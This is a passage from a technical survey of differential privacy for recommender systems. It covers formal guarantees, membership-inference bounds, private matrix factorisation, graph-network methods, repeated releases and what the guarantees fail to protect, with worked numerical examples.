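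The other tests were narrower. Escobedo's team retrained their attacker but used only one kind of network. Hu and Song used a two-layer network as both the filter and the attacker, which is the easiest case for the defence. Hayder used a single attack and left comparison with ordinary classifiers for later work. None of these studies tried an attack like Zhang and Liu's RAPI, which also draws on other users' histories.

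## Differential privacy for user-item interactions

Most of the defences so far rest on evidence that particular attacks failed against them, whereas differential privacy has a proof that limits every attack, including future ones. It turns the deletion test into a requirement that anything a shop publishes must be almost as likely to appear if the shop first deletes any one record.

### The definition and the choice of record

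Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. A program A that uses some randomness is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

P(A(D) ∈ S) ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × P(A(D′) ∈ S) + δ

A single record can change the probability of an output by up to about 11% at ε = 0.1, a factor of 2.7 at ε = 1, and a factor of 22,000 at ε = 10. The δ term allows a small chance that this limit fails. Researchers often set δ near 1/n, where n is the number of users. This is unsafe because a shop could publish one random customer's entire history and still satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n.

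The randomness usually comes from added noise. Suppose the shop publishes how many people have bought the glucose meter. One purchase changes this count by 1, so Laplace noise with an average size of 1/ε is enough. At ε = 0.5, 3 buyers might appear as 5, and 10,000 buyers as 9,998. The noise is the same size in both cases, so it distorts information about rare items much more.

The definition of differential privacy doesn't specify whether a record is a single interaction or a person's whole history, and the two choices give very different protection. Suppose Ana has 50 interactions and the shop guarantees ε = 0.5 for each. Deleting one interaction can change the probability of an output by a factor of up to e<sup>0.5</sup>, so deleting all 50 can change it by up to e<sup>25</sup>, or about 72 billion. The guarantee for Ana as a person is therefore only ε = 25. For this reason, *Private Matrix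 Factorization with Public Item Features* (Curmei, Krichene and colleagues, 2023) protects all of a user's ratings together, which is harder but closer to what people mean by privacy.

Protecting each interaction separately can fail to hide even a single fact about a user, because several interactions may reveal the same fact. Suppose Ana bought a glucose meter, test strips and a needle disposal box, which all point to diabetes. If each purchase is protected at ε = 0.5, the guarantee for the three together weakens to ε = 1.5.

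### The limit on membership inference

He and colleagues describe membership inference as a test between two hypotheses, that a record was in the training data or that it was not. Let S be all the outputs that would lead an attacker to answer "member". The true-positive rate is then the probability that the output falls in S when the record is present, and the false-positive rate is the same probability when it is absent. Putting these into the definition gives

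true-positive rate ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × false-positive rate + δ

If δ is zero, a flag can also multiply the odds that a suspicion is right by at most e<sup>ε</sup>. The last column applies this to the insurer who thinks there is a 20% chance that Ana bought a meter:

| ε | Most members caught at 1% false positives | Same at 0.01% false positives | Insurer's 20% can rise to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 0.016% | 29% |
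| 1 | 2.7% | 0.027% | 40% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 0.074% | 65% |
| 4 | 55% | 0.55% | 93% |
| 8 | No useful limit | 30% | 99.9% |

At ε = 8 and a 1% false-positive rate, the formula gives 2,981%, so it would allow an attacker to catch practically every member.

These limits hold even against an attacker who knows every other record in the data, and real attackers know far less. Parsarad and Wagner (2025), in *Privacy-Utility-Bias Trade-offs for Privacy-Preserving Recommender Systems*, cite findings that training with differential privacy protected people better than several newer defences even when ε was large. A model with ε = 8 may therefore be hard to attack in practice. But researchers have to test this by attacking the model, as with any other defence, because the proven limit at that ε is too weak to guarantee it.

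### Noise in averages and covariances

*Differentially Private Recommender Systems* (Mironov and McSherry, 2009) adapted several of the leading methods from the Netflix competition to differential privacy. It split each method into two phases. In the first, the system learns averages and covariances from everyone's ratings and adds noise to these statistics. In the second, it combines the noisy statistics with one person's ratings to recommend items to that person.

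In the first phase, the noise distorts the averages of rarely rated films most. In a simplified calculation, one rating can add up to 5 to a film's total number of stars, so ε = 0.5 calls for noise with an average size of 10. Dividing by the number of ratings gives an error of 0.001 stars for a film with 10,000 ratings and 0.5 stars for a film with 20. To limit this error, the method pulls the averages of rarely rated films towards the overall average. Covariances are harder to protect because someone who has rated 100 films affects 4,950 pairs of them, so the method gives less weight to people with long histories.

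Mironov and McSherry found that their private versions could still predict ratings better than Cinematch, the system Netflix was using, but they protected mainly single ratings. *Private Alternating Least Squares* (Chien, Jain and colleagues, 2021) reports that when later researchers required protection for users' whole histories, the private version of one of these methods did worse on the 400 most popular MovieLens films than predicting the same average rating every time. The MovieLens dataset also had far fewer users than Netflix's, which makes noise more harmful.

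### Recommendations to the person whose data they use

The second phase adds no noise to Ana's own ratings, and could hardly do so while still personalizing her recommendations. If her whole history were the record and her recommendations were the output, differential privacy would require her to get nearly the same recommendations whatever she had bought, so the system could offer her little more than bestsellers.

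Researchers avoid this with joint differential privacy, which applies the definition only to what other users receive. Chien and colleagues explain that anything passed from one user to another must be private, but each person can make full use of their own data. In the system Curmei's team describe, the protection holds even if all the other users pool what they see, so an attacker with any number of lookalike accounts would face the same limit.

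Joint privacy doesn't make every kind of recommendation possible. Machanavajjhala, Korolova and Das Sarma (2011), in *Personalized Social Recommendations: Accurate or Private?*, proved a lower bound on ε for systems that recommend from a social graph, for example by suggesting the person who shares the most friends with Ana. A simplified version of the argument goes like this:

1. Suppose the system recommends the best of n candidates with probability p, whatever the graph looks like.
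2. Pick any other candidate. Adding t links between that person and Ana's friends would make them the best candidate, and the system would then recommend them with probability p.
3. Privacy limits how much each link can change this probability. On the real graph, the system must therefore already recommend that person with a probability of at least p × e<sup>−εt</sup>.
4. The same is true of all n − 1 of the other candidates, and the probabilities can't add up to more than 1.

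Rearranging gives

ε ≥ (1/t) × ln((n − 1) × p / (1 − p))

If the best of a million candidates shares four friends with Ana, five new links are enough to put a stranger ahead. To recommend the best candidate half the time, a system then needs an ε of at least 2.8. With ε = 1, its chance of recommending the best candidate is at most about 1 in 6,700. None of the five links belongs to Ana, so letting the system use her own data freely doesn't help. Machanavajjhala's team concluded that private recommendations of this kind could be good only for a small share of users, or if the privacy was weak.

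The lower bound on ε depends mostly on t, the number of records that decide the answer. The bound is high for a nearest-neighbour recommender with three neighbours, because one or two purchases by a neighbour can put an item at the top of the list. With a million items and t = 2, the minimum ε is 6.9. The bound is much lower for a system that learns from broad patterns. If making an arbitrary item Ana's best match would require changing 200 people's histories, the minimum falls to 0.07.

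### Private matrix factorisation

Matrix factorisation learns such broad patterns. Chien's team built a private version of alternating least squares, a standard way of training it, in which each round has three steps:

1. The server sends out the current item embeddings.
2. For each user, the system fits a user embedding to that person's own ratings without noise, and shortens it if it exceeds a fixed length.
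3. The server, which users have to trust with their data, recalculates each item embedding with noise. It counts only a limited number of ratings per person.

With r<sub>ui</sub> for user u's rating of item i, the third step is

q<sub>i</sub> = (Σ p<sub>u</sub>p<sub>u</sub><sup>T</sup> + λI + G)<sup>−1</sup> × (Σ r<sub>ui</sub>p<sub>u</sub> + g)

where G and g are noise, and λ is a constant that keeps the embeddings small. Suppose embeddings are single numbers, every user's is 1, everyone rates the item half a star above average, and λ is zero. Without noise, the item's embedding is 0.5. If G is 10 and g is −10, an item with 1,000 ratings gets (500 − 10)/(1,000 + 10), or 0.49. An item with 20 ratings gets (10 − 10)/(20 + 10), which is zero.

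Chien and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing each person's least-rated films when they had to limit the number of ratings. They could also train only on the more popular films, and predict the person's own average rating for the rest. These are the typical errors in stars on MovieLens-10M, with whole histories protected in the private versions:

| Version | Error |
|---|---|
| No privacy, all ratings | 0.785 |
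| No privacy, at most 50 ratings per person | 0.812 |
| ε = 10, 50 ratings per person chosen at random | 0.870 |
| ε = 10, each person's 50 least-rated films | 0.854 |

About two-fifths of the lost accuracy comes from using fewer ratings, before any noise is added. The best private error is 9% higher than the error without privacy and at least 7% lower than the previous best private method's. The reported results on a separate task, choosing films from MovieLens-20M, are comparable to the best earlier figures for matrix factorisation without privacy. But with an ε of 10, an attacker's odds of membership could rise by a factor of up to 22,000, so the guarantee alone gives little indication of how well such a model would withstand an attack.

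Later work has concentrated on rare items. *Multi-Task Differential Privacy Under Distribution Skew* (Krichene, Jain and colleagues, 2023) treats each person's privacy as a budget to divide among the items they have rated. The error for each item is proportional to 1/(share of the budget × number of buyers). For a customer who has bought one item with 10,000 buyers and another with 100, an equal split gives a total relative error of 0.0202. Giving the rare item ten-elevenths of the budget lowers the total to 0.0121, because the popular item has enough buyers to keep its error low with a smaller share. The number of buyers is itself private, so the system must add noise to that estimate too. The method improved accuracy on rare items with little effect on popular ones, and set new records for private recommendation on two standard benchmarks.

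Curmei's team instead used public facts about the items, such as a film's genre or director. Their method treats each genre or director as an extra user who has "rated" all the matching films, and whose data needs no noise. This closed much of the gap between private and non-private models, especially at strict privacy settings. Stricter settings also made the system rely more on the public facts, so it gradually shifted from collaborative filtering to recommending films similar to those a person had liked.

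Neural recommenders usually get their differential privacy guarantee from DP-SGD, which limits how far each training example can move the model and adds noise to every update. Parsarad and Wagner tested it on MovieLens-1M and Yelp reviews. Neural collaborative filtering lost less than 10% of its ranking accuracy at an ε of about 1, whereas DP-SGD reduced hits by 92% in the tests against MINER. Two matrix factorisation methods lost more accuracy, especially for people with niche tastes, and a variational autoencoder did worst.

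DP-SGD usually protects one training example, which in a recommender is often a single interaction. In that case, ε = 1 per interaction becomes ε = 50 for someone with 50 interactions, so it is not necessarily a stronger guarantee than Chien's ε = 10.

### Noise in graph networks

A recommender that uses a graph network can also leave the graph unchanged and add noise to the sum over neighbours that forms each node's embedding. *Towards Differential Privacy in Sequential Recommendation* (Hu and Fang, 2023) does this in DIPSGNN, which predicts the next item a person will choose. DIPSGNN turns each person's history into a small graph with a link from each item to the next. If Ana bought the cookbook, then the tent, then the novel, her graph has two links.

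The system scales every vector to the same length C before adding them up, so removing one link changes a sum by exactly C. If the noise in each position has a standard deviation of σ and the network repeats the aggregation T times, the guarantee is

ε = TC²/(2σ²) + C√(2T ln(1/δ))/σ

Hu and Fang compared this with adding noise to the graph itself and with DP-SGD, all at ε = 5. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the right item was among the top 20:

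| Where the noise goes | MovieLens-1M | Yelp | Tmall, a shopping site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (best ordinary model) | 21.3 | 7.3 | 24.9 |
| The sums (DIPSGNN) | 21.1 | 7.2 | 21.0 |
| The graph | 17.6 | 6.8 | 20.4 |
| The training updates (DP-SGD) | 4.6 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

On two of the datasets, adding privacy seems to barely reduce accuracy, but the proof covers only the sums. After calculating them, the network builds Ana's profile by combining the vectors of the items in her history, and it trains on which item she chose next, without adding noise in either step. Anything computed from a private result stays private, as Hu and Fang argue, but these steps use the original data again. DP-SGD adds noise to everything the model learns from the interactions, so the comparison with it is unfair.

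The size of the noise also suggests that DIPSGNN's accuracy comes from the unprotected steps. On MovieLens, the best vector length was 0.2. With one round of aggregation and δ at one in a million, the formula requires noise of about 0.2 in each of 150 positions, so the noise is more than ten times as long as the vector it hides.

The unit of protection, a single link, is also small. Hu and Fang state that deleting an interaction changes one link, but removing the tent from Ana's history would delete two links and create a new one from the cookbook to the novel. The average MovieLens user in their data has 96 interactions and so about 95 links, which at ε = 5 per link gives a total ε of about 475. DIPSGNN also adds noise to features such as age and gender, at ε = 20, the same value GERAI uses.

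Much of the newer work on private graph networks has not been tested on recommendation. In *EdgeRefine* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the owner of a graph randomly flips some of its entries before sending it to a server, which then tries to work out which links are real. At ε = 2.5, each entry has a 7.6% chance of being flipped. In Berke and colleagues' Amazon data, that rate would give each customer about 69,000 false purchases, compared with roughly 400 real ones.

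EdgeRefine removes false links by checking whether two nodes share neighbours, and it classified nodes in citation, co-author and product networks almost as accurately as noise-free models. The check can't work directly on a user-item graph because users are linked only to items and items only to users. A user and an item therefore never share a neighbour, whether or not the link between them is real.

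Decentralised designs remove the trusted server. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2023) propose one called DGREC in *Decentralized Graph Neural Network for Privacy-Preserving Recommendation*. Users choose which interactions to make public, and their devices train together by passing encoded updates to friends or to people with similar tastes. The team tested DGREC on three public recommendation datasets. They prove a form of differential privacy for the shared updates but also describe the method as free of noise. If "free of noise" means that a friend recovers the exact update, both claims can't be true of the same output, because an exact result that depends on a user's data is never differentially private. The interactions that users publish have no protection.

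*Differentially private and decentralized randomized power method* (2024) takes a simpler approach, in which users jointly compute the main patterns in the item-item similarity matrix. With an ε between 5 and 10, the result differed from the exact one by about a tenth on EachMovie, a film-rating dataset. On MovieLens, the same error required an ε of about 20. The method still needed only about a quarter of the ε that an earlier centralised method did.

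### Publishing again and again

All these guarantees cover a single release, but a shop that updates its lists every day makes hundreds of releases a year. If each daily release has ε = 0.1, simple addition gives a total ε of 36.5 after a year. A tighter calculation that allows a δ of one in a million gives about 14. In 2011, Calandrino considered this buildup of privacy loss over repeated releases an unsolved problem.

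Parsarad and Wagner point out that if a system adds noise to its answers, the privacy loss grows with every query. The designs of Chien's and Curmei's teams avoid this by adding noise to the item embeddings instead. A user can then request recommendations repeatedly without increasing the loss, because each list depends only on those embeddings and the user's own history. The loss grows only when the operator retrains the model.

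*Multi-Selection for Recommendation Systems* (2025) presents a proof of concept for a different design, in which a user sends a noisy query to a deep-learning film recommender. The noise hides the user's tastes from the recommender, but repeated queries are a problem here too. If the user's device drew fresh noise each time, averaging 100 queries about the same tastes would remove nine-tenths of the noise.

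For statistics that change over time, Dwork, Naor, Pitassi and Rothblum had already published a partial answer in *Differential Privacy Under Continual Observation* (2010). Suppose a shop wants to publish a running total of the meter's sales every day for eight days. It adds noise to the sales for each day, each pair of days, each block of four and the whole period. The running total for day 7 is then the sum of three noisy numbers: days 1 to 4, days 5 and 6, and day 7. A purchase on day 3 affects only four of the noisy numbers, but six of the eight running totals. The advantage grows with time, and over 1,024 days each purchase affects only 11 noisy numbers. Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues (2021) used the same idea to train neural networks in *Practical and Private (Deep) Learning without Sampling or Shuffling*, though they tested it on images and text.

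Related-items lists are much harder to protect than sales totals because they depend on pairs of items. When someone with 50 items buys another, 50 pair counts change, which affects 550 noisy numbers over 1,024 days. At ε = 1, each number would need noise with a typical size of about 100. That noise would barely affect the count for two bestsellers with 50,000 shared buyers, but it would obscure the count for a rare pair with three. The guarantee would also cover only one purchase. A customer's privacy loss grows with each purchase unless the shop stops counting their data after a certain point.

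No one appears to have published a recommender that updates continually, protects a user's whole history for as long as they use it, and stays accurate at a small ε.

### Patterns that hold without the person

Differential privacy limits what an attacker can learn from the inclusion of Ana's data, but not what they could have learned without it. However small ε is, an insurer can still learn from a differentially private model that people who buy test strips usually own a meter. If the insurer then sees test strips mentioned in a review Ana wrote, it can infer that she probably owns a meter too.

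Joint privacy also doesn't cover Ana's own recommendations if someone else sees them. Other people's records may contain facts about her too. If her husband bought the meter for her on his own account, a guarantee for her history doesn't cover that purchase, but a guarantee for his would.

Differential privacy therefore addresses only one of the two complaints Ana might make, the one about her own record. It can even make the other more likely, if the guarantee leads a shop to publish a model it could not safely have published before and strangers use that model to make better guesses about her.
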